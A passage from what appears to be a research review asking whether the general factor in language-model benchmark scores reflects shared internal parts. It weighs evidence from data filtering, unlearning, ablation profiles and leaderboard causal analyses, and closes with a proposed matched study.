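Researchers can also keep a network's design fixed and vary its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored at about chance level on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on MMLU questions about biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. A difference in training data can therefore lower one capability and leave a closely related one almost unchanged.

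A model could also score low after filtering because it has seen too few multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text relevant to biological threats, checked this by giving models extra training on the question format. The extra training made little difference, so the filtered models probably lacked the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford also compared two ways of filtering medical text out of training data, using models with 521 million parameters. One removed whole documents and the other removed only the medical words and passages. When both had made the models equally bad at predicting medical text, removing whole documents had harmed performance on biology more. Some of that harm must have come from losing the documents' other content. Overlap in the text was therefore enough to produce a joint loss in medicine and biology, without any damage to a trained network.

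Related text can also help with a subject it isn't about. When Shilov and colleagues left biology articles out of the Wikipedia training data but kept the number of training steps the same, the model was better than usual at predicting articles on culture, geography and history, because more of its training went to them, but worse on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Even a perfect method for unlearning biology would therefore probably harm those three subjects. We can't tell from this result whether the biology articles contained useful medical facts or helped the model build parts that it also uses for medicine.

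### What can a model learn without examples?

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) withheld training on replying to check in chess. All the models read complete games, but for some models, training ignored every prediction made when the player was in check, about 7% of all positions. If a skill depends only on its own examples, these models should not have learned how to reply to check.

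One such model, with 64 million parameters, assigned about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. But the legal reply it rated most likely matched the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. It had apparently learned from other positions how to judge moves, but had not learned that a player must respond to check.

Much of this help came from related positions. When Marosi and Antal also left out positions where a careless move would expose the king, the estimated contribution of the rest of the training data fell by 63%. Leaving out random groups of positions reduced it by 19% or 33%.

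The models also learned the missing skill quickly once its examples returned. The most advanced chess models needed 3.1% to 7.5% of the data that a new model needed, including the steps required to restart training. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, in which the researchers swapped the labels of the correct moves, as to learn the true rule. The models had therefore already learned something specifically useful for replying to check, and weren't just quick to learn in general. A model with 7 billion parameters also learned the programming language Rust quickly. After training with only 3% of the usual amount of Rust code, it predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once more Rust code was added, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the training data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach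 the same accuracy.

The simplest explanation is that the models reused parts they had developed for other purposes, which supports the shared-substrate hypothesis. But the researchers didn't find any one part that was responsible. Removing the representation through which attacked squares influence king moves increased the data needed to learn the skill by only 2.9% compared with removing a random representation. The network may have had other ways to produce the same result.

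Transfer between similar skills was limited too. Training a model on replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked, raised its probability of a legal reply to such checks from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply to check, the probability fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35.

### When related data produce shared parts

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) controlled how far training on a subject affected shared weights. They added a small module for each of several selected subjects to an otherwise ordinary network. Text on one of these subjects always changed that subject's module, and with a chosen probability it also changed the weights that all subjects use. Raising that probability improved the model's performance on the subject but made the subject harder to remove, since more of the knowledge was outside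 the module. The same text can therefore produce more or less sharing, depending on which weights it is allowed to change.

Removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. In a test with children's stories, the researchers expressed each result as the fraction of a normal model's training that would give equally good predictions. For one story topic, the fraction was 0.61 after removing its module and 0.65 in a model that had never seen the topic. For the remaining stories, the fractions were 0.94 and 0.96. Even the lower fractions represent a lot of ability, which both models must have gained from other stories. Removing modules remained a close substitute for filtering the training data in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

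In ordinary models, the link between data and organisation is harder to establish. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a country and its currency. The more often the two names appeared together in the training data, the more reliably researchers could change the model's answer by making a simple linear edit to its activations (a correlation of 0.82). But frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways, so the correlation does not establish that frequency is the cause.

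*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) controlled the co-occurrences directly by further training existing models on text that included invented entities, each belonging to a category. When members of a category shared properties, the models extended a property of one member more readily to others in its category than to members of other categories. This difference disappeared when members of a category had no properties in common. Patterns in the data therefore determined which entities the models treated as related, though this doesn't show that the models represented those entities with the same neurons.

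The order of training also matters. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) counted the neurons that models used for both languages in each of 105 language pairs. When models were trained on both languages from the start, grammatical similarity did not predict how many neurons the languages shared. The later training on the second language began, the more strongly similarity predicted that number.

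Mixing two languages within a sentence has less consistent effects. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), mixing greatly changed how models represented English and Chinese words but had only a limited effect for English and Dutch. Gaber and colleagues found that mixing English and Arabic words raised their score for shared facts to only 2.2%. Changing a model's representations doesn't necessarily make knowledge available across languages.

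Training data also seem to affect the relations between test scores more than network design does. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted the losses of over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, on one set of texts or questions against their losses on another. Models trained on the same data lay close to a single curve. The curve moved substantially when the training data changed, but hardly at all when model size changed, and only a little when a transformer was replaced with Mamba, a design without attention.

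This supports exposure as an explanation for how benchmark scores are related. But the researchers also suggest that networks with different designs may develop similar solutions when trained on the same data. If so, the data would determine the curve by shaping how the networks are organised internally, and both hypotheses would be partly right.

### Are well-connected facts harder to forget?

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (revised 2026), Shah, Hu and Le studied entanglement among the facts that researchers want a model to forget. They used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and questions about Harry Potter and US senators. For each subject, they built a network linking names that appeared together in the source texts. A question received a high entanglement score if it mentioned many names close to the most prominent ones.

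Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method, which trained the models to give generic answers in place of the real ones, weakened these correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other method combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. It made the correlations negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, with averages between −0.14 and −0.25.

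Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. That would be an effect of shared machinery. However, the entanglement score is calculated entirely from the wording of the question and the source texts, so it measures exposure rather than how the network is organised. Prominent names probably appear in more of the forget set, so gradient ascent would train against them more often. This would produce the same reversal even if the model stored every fact separately.

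The researchers also rewrote questions to raise or lower their entanglement scores, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the change.

| Change to the question | Generic-answer method | Gradient ascent with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| High score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

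The directions of the changes match the correlations, and Shah and colleagues take this as evidence of a causal effect. But rewriting a question changes the prompt, not the model's weights. An extra name can also serve as a hint, which might explain why the changes are so much larger than we would expect from the weak correlations.

Two other results fit poorly with the reversal. Before the rewriting, models unlearned with gradient ascent did better on questions with high entanglement scores than on those with low scores, 37% against 13%. Rephrasing questions as requests from an authority, which raised their average entanglement score, also increased these models' share of correct answers by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight combinations. The study is good evidence that unlearning methods can affect the same facts differently, but it provides little evidence about shared weights.

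### Does a shared part do the same work for both tasks?

A part that two capabilities both depend on may not perform a computation they share. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this for attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

The clearest example is a set of five attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract times. Ablating them lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.88 for questions about times and by at most 0.49 for any other kind of question. A simple classifier could extract information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the most important head's normal activations while the model processed the question reversed 82% of the damage from ablating that head. By the usual standards, this head seems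 to help select the right calculation.

Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition question into a subtraction question. If the activations carried an instruction to add, the model should have moved towards the answer that addition would give. The log probability of that answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activations came from another subtraction question. The head therefore seems to carry broad information about the question, such as its context or format, rather than a specific instruction to add.

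Quirke tested clean transfer in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and it failed in all of them. The method can detect some transferable states. A known task signal raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. So the failures don't prove that these models lack a transferable instruction, which could be spread over many attention heads or located in the feed-forward layers.

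If ablating a component lowers performance on several tasks, this can show that the tasks depend on the same component without showing that they use the same ability. An attention head that only keeps the question available would count as shared machinery but would be a poor candidate for a general reasoning mechanism.

### Experiments that vary exposure, organisation or both

The table lists what each hypothesis predicts in its simplest form. A mixture of the two hypotheses can fit every row. Only the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues measures collateral damage from unlearning while holding the training data fixed.

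| Experiment | What varied | Prediction if parts are shared | Prediction if only exposure matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wybitul and colleagues | Organisation | Less joint damage when biology is more separate | Equal damage in all six models | About 4, 1.3 and 4 times less harm, depending on the method |
| Wang and colleagues | Organisation | Losing experts hurts more when subjects share them | Similar losses, because the data are the same | Losses of about 1 and over 10 points |
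| Gaber and colleagues | Both | Facts transfer when the two copies share embeddings | Facts never transfer between copies | Almost no transfer with separate embeddings, 83% with half of each shared |
| Roland and colleagues | Both | Removal is less clean when a subject's text can change shared weights | Removal is equally clean at every setting | Less clean |
| Rathi and Radford | Exposure | Biology may suffer without medical text | Biology suffers only if its own text disappears too | No noticeable loss in biology exams; more harm from removing whole documents |
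| Marosi and Antal | Exposure | Other training supplies part of a withheld skill | A skill needs its own examples | Much of the skill learned without examples, the rest quickly |
| *Latent Taxonomies* | Exposure | Properties spread among entities that the data link | The model learns only the stated properties | Properties spread more within a category, if its members have some in common |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Both | Relations between tests may change with the network's design | Relations between tests follow the data | Large changes with data, small ones with design |

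## Do damage patterns match the factors found across models?

Nobody appears to have measured both damage patterns and cross-model factors on the same models and benchmarks, so there is no direct answer yet. The closest available comparison involves GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Scores on the two are related across models beyond what the general factor explains, but different ablations harm them within one model. This comparison uses only ten ablations, too few to settle the question.

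### What a mathematics benchmark depends on

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) used ablation to find out which abilities popular benchmarks require. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of stored facts, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten reviewers who saw a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92% of the time.

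For each ability, the researchers estimated how much every weight in the feed-forward (MLP) layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mattered:

importance = |gradient of the loss on the ability's questions × weight|

This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then set the top 1.024% of these weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. In their trials, this was the smallest share that gave a clear effect specific to the ability. The Ability Impact Score (AIS) expresses each loss as a share of what the model could do beyond guessing:

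$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance score}}$$

A score of 0 means no effect, 1 means the model fell to chance level, and a negative score means it improved.

For example, ablating the weights for contextual recall (finding details in a passage) lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77.3% to 73.5%. Kim and colleagues give the chance level as 0 because the model has to write its own answer, so the AIS should be 3.8/77.3, or 0.049. Their results table lists 0.072, which is what the formula gives if chance is 25%. Using the wrong chance level wouldn't change how abilities rank within a benchmark, but it makes comparisons between benchmarks unreliable. On NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%, which implies an AIS of 0.33, but the table lists 0.088.

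These are the published scores for GSM8K and two programming benchmarks:

| Ablated ability | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge recall | 0.091 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Contextual recall | 0.072 | 0.149 | 0.092 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
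| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.058 | 0.273 | 0.122 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.168 | 0.132 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

GSM8K depended most on knowledge recall and on understanding how the people and things in a passage are related. Quantitative reasoning came joint sixth. This is plausible, since a model has to understand the story in a word problem before it can calculate. But the differences are small. Of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the model got about 63 more wrong after the knowledge ablation and about 41 more wrong after the quantitative one. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error, and a gap of 22 questions could be partly chance.

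Of the 100 combinations of ability and benchmark, 95 had positive scores. But removing 1% of the feed-forward weights might lower most scores whichever weights were removed, and the researchers report no control that removed randomly chosen weights, so the result may not indicate a positive manifold inside a single model.

They repeated the profiles with two other models of similar size and found similarities between 0.53 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.64. They take this as evidence that the profiles are broadly consistent. However, their measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between two sets of proportions), gives high values to almost any pair of profiles. If one model's scores for the ten abilities rose evenly from 0 to 9 and another's fell evenly from 9 to 0, the formula as printed would also give 0.64. So the average is weak evidence that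 the three models depend on the same abilities.

### Do the profiles resemble factor loadings?

If the group factors found across models reflect shared parts, benchmarks in the same group should be sensitive to the same ablations. Krakauer found that GSM8K and HumanEval still correlated at 0.53 after subtracting the general factor. In the table above, their columns correlate at only 0.03. The two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, correlate at 0.56, so the columns do reflect some similarity between tests of the same skill.

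With only ten abilities, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.03 runs from about −0.6 to 0.65, so the mismatch may not be real. Krakauer's figure is also uncertain because it comes from 19 models.

The damage pattern doesn't match the general factor well either. In an analysis by Krakauer, HumanEval's weight in the leading component was only 0.20, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for MMLU, MATH and two other benchmarks. Yet HumanEval had the highest average AIS of any benchmark, at 0.19. If the ablations had mainly damaged a general ability, we would expect the largest losses on benchmarks with high weights. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a single wrong symbol can make a program fail, so HumanEval may be sensitive to damage of any kind.

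Loadings and AIS values would be hard to compare even with more precise data, because a loading describes how scores vary across many models, while an AIS is measured by damaging one model. Kim and colleagues chose their ten abilities in advance from theories of human intelligence, whereas factor analysis derives its factors from the scores. They also removed the same number of weights for every ability, which doesn't guarantee equally severe damage. The group factors that Burnell and colleagues found came from entirely different tasks.

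### Fine-tuning as an intervention on capabilities

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) try to draw causal conclusions from leaderboard scores. They treat the fine-tuning behind each model on the Open LLM Leaderboard as an intervention that changes some capabilities, which may then affect others. From the scores of over 1,500 models on six benchmarks, they infer that general problem solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics.

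Their method has three steps:

1. Group the models by base model, so that models in a group share the same original training.
2. In each group, look for sources of variation in the scores that are statistically independent of one another.
3. Search for one way of converting benchmark scores into three capabilities that works for every group and puts the capabilities in a consistent order. The source for the first capability can affect all three, the source for the second can affect the last two, and the source for the third affects only the last.

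In equations, the model for one group is

benchmark scores = *G* × capabilities

instruction following = *a* × general ability + own source

mathematics = *b* × general ability + *c* × instruction following + own source

The matrix *G* is the same for every group, but the weights *a*, *b* and *c* can differ. The estimate of *c* was about 0.3 for the two Llama base models and 0.54 to 0.59 for the two Qwen ones.

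These relations are all linear, which may be reasonable over a narrow range of scores but not close to zero or full marks. The three capabilities reproduced four of the six benchmarks almost perfectly, but GPQA and MUSR less well.

The assumption of a shared structure is harder to defend. Among the eight most common base models, the researchers found five whose fine-tuned versions had similar patterns of scores. They then left out one of the five because the causal model fitted better without it. When they added two other base models, a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills replaced the general capability, though the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. In a separate analysis of three MMLU subjects, the method put college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, which Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive. The order it finds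 therefore need not match how models learn skills.

Comparing models with the same base model removes differences in their original training, which is an advantage over most factor analyses, but the models still differ in how people chose to fine-tune them. Jin and colleagues warn about a related problem when they estimate the average effect of fine-tuning: developers may pick Qwen for mathematical projects because they expect it to do well.

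Across the whole leaderboard, the leading component explained 76% of the variance. Among models with the same base, it explained between 63% and 91%, depending on the base, so differences in pretraining can't be the only reason scores rise and fall together. But some fine-tuned models on the leaderboard perform worse than their base models. When the researchers removed them, scores on two general reasoning benchmarks varied much less. Part of the general component among models with the same base may therefore come from fine-tuning that damaged models broadly, as in the damage matrix of Jin and Ren.

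### Did improving instruction following improve mathematics?

In the leaderboard analysis, the researchers didn't choose or control the fine-tuning, and they inferred what it had changed from the same scores they wanted to explain. The analysis therefore isn't intervention evidence in the usual sense. They did run one experiment, in which they fine-tuned four base models on IFEval, a benchmark that tests how well models follow precise instructions, and then tested them on all six benchmarks.

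The fitted causal model predicts the size of the effect on mathematics. The IFEval score has a weight of 0.93 in the model's instruction-following capability. For Llama-3-8B, *c* is 0.27, so a gain of 38 points on IFEval should add about 38 × 0.93 × 0.27, or 9.5 points, in mathematics. This calculation ignores changes on the other benchmarks. The table compares such predictions with the results on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

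| Base model | Gain on IFEval (points) | Predicted gain in mathematics | Actual gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 9.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | Not in the causal model | −1 |

The Qwen models improved by only a third to a half as much as predicted, and Llama didn't improve at all. Jin and colleagues trained on IFEval's own instructions, so the models may partly have learned the test, which would explain a weak effect on mathematics. They also point out that instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard are much better at mathematics than their base models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average rose from 29% to 55%. But developers train those models on many other things, often including mathematics.

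Another concern is that the capability definitions overlap. The "mathematics" capability is almost exactly the MATH score, and the "instruction following" capability also includes the MATH score, with a weight of 0.77. Some of the estimated link between the two could therefore come from counting the MATH score in both.

The researchers didn't test the rest of the order in the same way. They tried to raise general ability by fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, but this barely improved the score on that benchmark. They didn't try to improve mathematics alone, because fine-tuning on mathematics often damages other skills, so we don't know whether better mathematics would improve instruction following just as much. The study provides weak intervention evidence for one link, and none for a general capability that drives the other capabilities.

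### "Ablation damage is local, so there is no general factor"

This argument is attractive because it seems to replace a statistical dispute with an experiment. Written out in full, it has four steps before the conclusion:

1. *Ablating the parts that matter for one capability harms that capability and largely spares the others.* Han and colleagues found this across their four domains. Kim and colleagues found small losses almost everywhere, and Qin and colleagues disabled whole models with a few neurons. The statement is true of some ways of choosing parts, but not of ablation in general.

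2. *If one part of the model supported every capability, these ablations would have damaged it.* This is the weakest step. Attribution patching can miss shared parts, MathNeuro spares them by design, and redundancy can hide them.

3. *So no part of the model supports every capability.* Even thorough ablations would only count against a concentrated part. If a general cause were spread thinly over thousands of components, removing a few of them would cause small losses everywhere, which are easy to dismiss as noise.

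4. *A general factor would have to be such a part.* This is true only of the internal claim, which places the common cause inside each model. The summary claim only describes the scores of undamaged models, which no ablation can change, and the common-cause claim could be true even if the capabilities shared no parts.

It therefore doesn't follow that there is no general factor. If several methods capable of finding a shared part all failed to find one, the internal claim would probably be false for the models tested. That would be a useful result, but it would require ablations designed to find general machinery, and most studies of selective damage weren't designed for that.

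Broad damage does not prove a general factor either, because a part that every capability needs may work equally well in every model.

### Why a factor need not describe any one model

Inferring a part of the model from a factor also has a logical problem, which Borsboom and colleagues illustrate with a person called John. Suppose a test theory implies that someone with John's level of intelligence has a 70% chance of answering "2 + 2" correctly. This could mean that John would be right on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level always get the question right and the other 30% never do. In the second case, John's answers aren't random, and the 70% describes only the group.

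Test scores from many people fit both readings equally well. To draw conclusions about John from group data, researchers must also assume that the same model holds within each person as between people. This assumption, called local homogeneity, doesn't follow from the rest of the theory. Borsboom and colleagues add that it can't be tested, because John would have to answer the same question many times and be brainwashed in between. They call the unsupported step from groups to individuals a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its members.

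Researchers can test part of this with language models by giving one model the same question a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and comparing its success rate with the share of equally capable models that answer correctly. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the general factor is a cause inside the model.

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison in people. In the study, 101 adults took nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 days each. One set of correlations was based on differences between people, and another was calculated for each person from day-to-day changes in their scores. The two differed reliably, and the general factor was much weaker within people. An index of how evenly all nine tests contributed to the leading component,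 with a maximum of 3, was 2.93 for differences between people and 2.08 for daily changes. Removing longer-term trends, such as improvement with practice, lowered the figure for daily changes to 1.06.

The difference also affected predictions. The researchers predicted a person's score on a test on a given day from that person's other results that day and the correlations found between people. After they removed the trends, these predictions were no better for most tests than using the person's average. The study shows that a strong general factor between individuals can coexist with a much weaker one within them. But ordinary daily variation is much milder than damage, so we can't infer from it what ablation would do to a language model.

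The adults' patterns also differed from one another, but language models' patterns may be more alike. When Han and colleagues compared the ablation results of their six models, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.59, which means that the larger of two losses was the same in both models being compared roughly 80% of the time.

### How to test both on the same models

A few studies come close to a direct comparison. Han and colleagues have a damage matrix for 46 tasks, but only six models, which is far too few for a factor analysis. *Benchmark Profiling* covers only three models. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) links cognitive skills, datasets and parts of models in one network. However, ChatGPT identified the skills behind each dataset, so the groups of skills don't come from correlations among models' scores.

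A matched study could work as follows. The numbers are only suggestions.

1. Choose 60 open models, each from a separate training run, and leave out fine-tuned copies and merged models. Test them on 12 benchmarks in the same answer format, four each for mathematics, language and factual knowledge.
2. Use 40 of the models to estimate every benchmark's loading on a general factor and on group factors. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12.
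3. In each of the other 20 models, ablate the parts that matter most for one benchmark at a time. Choose the parts using half of that benchmark's questions, without comparing it with the other benchmarks, and measure the damage on the remaining half and on the other 11. This gives a damage matrix with 12 rows and 12 columns for every model.
4. Increase each ablation until the model has lost half of its above-chance score on the targeted benchmark, so that all 12 are equally severe for their targets. For comparison, ablate random parts until the model's perplexity rises by the same amount.

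*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) similarly recommends varying the size of the ablation and comparing ablations that do equal harm to the model overall. Its main ablation raised perplexity so much that general corruption of the model might explain part of the results.

The researchers should also repeat the study with a second way of choosing which parts to damage, because a match with the factors that appears with only one method would be weak evidence about the models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits that one method found for different tasks in Gemma-2 models shared most of their components, with overlaps of 0.62 to 1. The circuits for Boolean logic and for working out who receives something in a sentence were identical. With another method, changing one setting reduced the average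 overlap across models from about 0.38 to almost zero.

To compare the two structures, the researchers could calculate the joint damage for each pair of benchmarks *i* and *j*:

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{ij} + D_{ji})$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the share of its above-chance score on benchmark *j* that the model loses when *i* is the target, minus the share it loses on *j* from the random ablation. Twelve benchmarks give 66 pairs. The measure of agreement would be the rank correlation, across those pairs, between joint damage and the two benchmarks' correlation across models after subtracting the general factor. Shuffling the benchmarks' names in one of the two tables thousands of times, and recalculating the rank correlation each time, would show how much agreement chance produces.

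A common alternative, Tucker's congruence coefficient, would be misleading here. It measures how close two lists of numbers are to being proportional, so lists of positive numbers tend to score highly even if they rise and fall in different places. The GSM8K and HumanEval columns in *Benchmark Profiling* have a congruence of 0.90 but a correlation of 0.03. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a related problem when comparing language models' answers to questionnaires with people's. On one questionnaire, 10 of 37 models had match values that researchers conventionally accept as showing the same structure, but those values were within the range that shuffled questions produce.

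The general factor needs a separate test because the measure above leaves it out. For each benchmark, the researchers could average the losses caused by ablations aimed at the other 11, and check whether benchmarks with higher general loadings lose more. With only 12 benchmarks, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 to reach the usual level of statistical significance, so a larger set would be better.

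| Joint damage matches the group factors | Losses match the general loadings | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Shared parts contribute to both kinds of factor |
| Yes | No | Related benchmarks share parts, but the general factor comes from something else, such as training budgets |
| No | Yes | Some parts serve many benchmarks, and the group factors come from something else, such as developers' priorities |
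| No | No | The factors mainly reflect causes outside the finished models, or the ablations missed the shared parts |

The damage patterns could still match the factors only because the training text shapes both the correlations and which parts the capabilities share. To check this, the researchers could train some of the models themselves, varying the amounts of mathematical, linguistic and factual text independently. If mathematics and factual knowledge no longer correlated across those models, but ablations aimed at one still harmed the other, the original correlation would have come from the training mixture, even though the two capabilities share parts.
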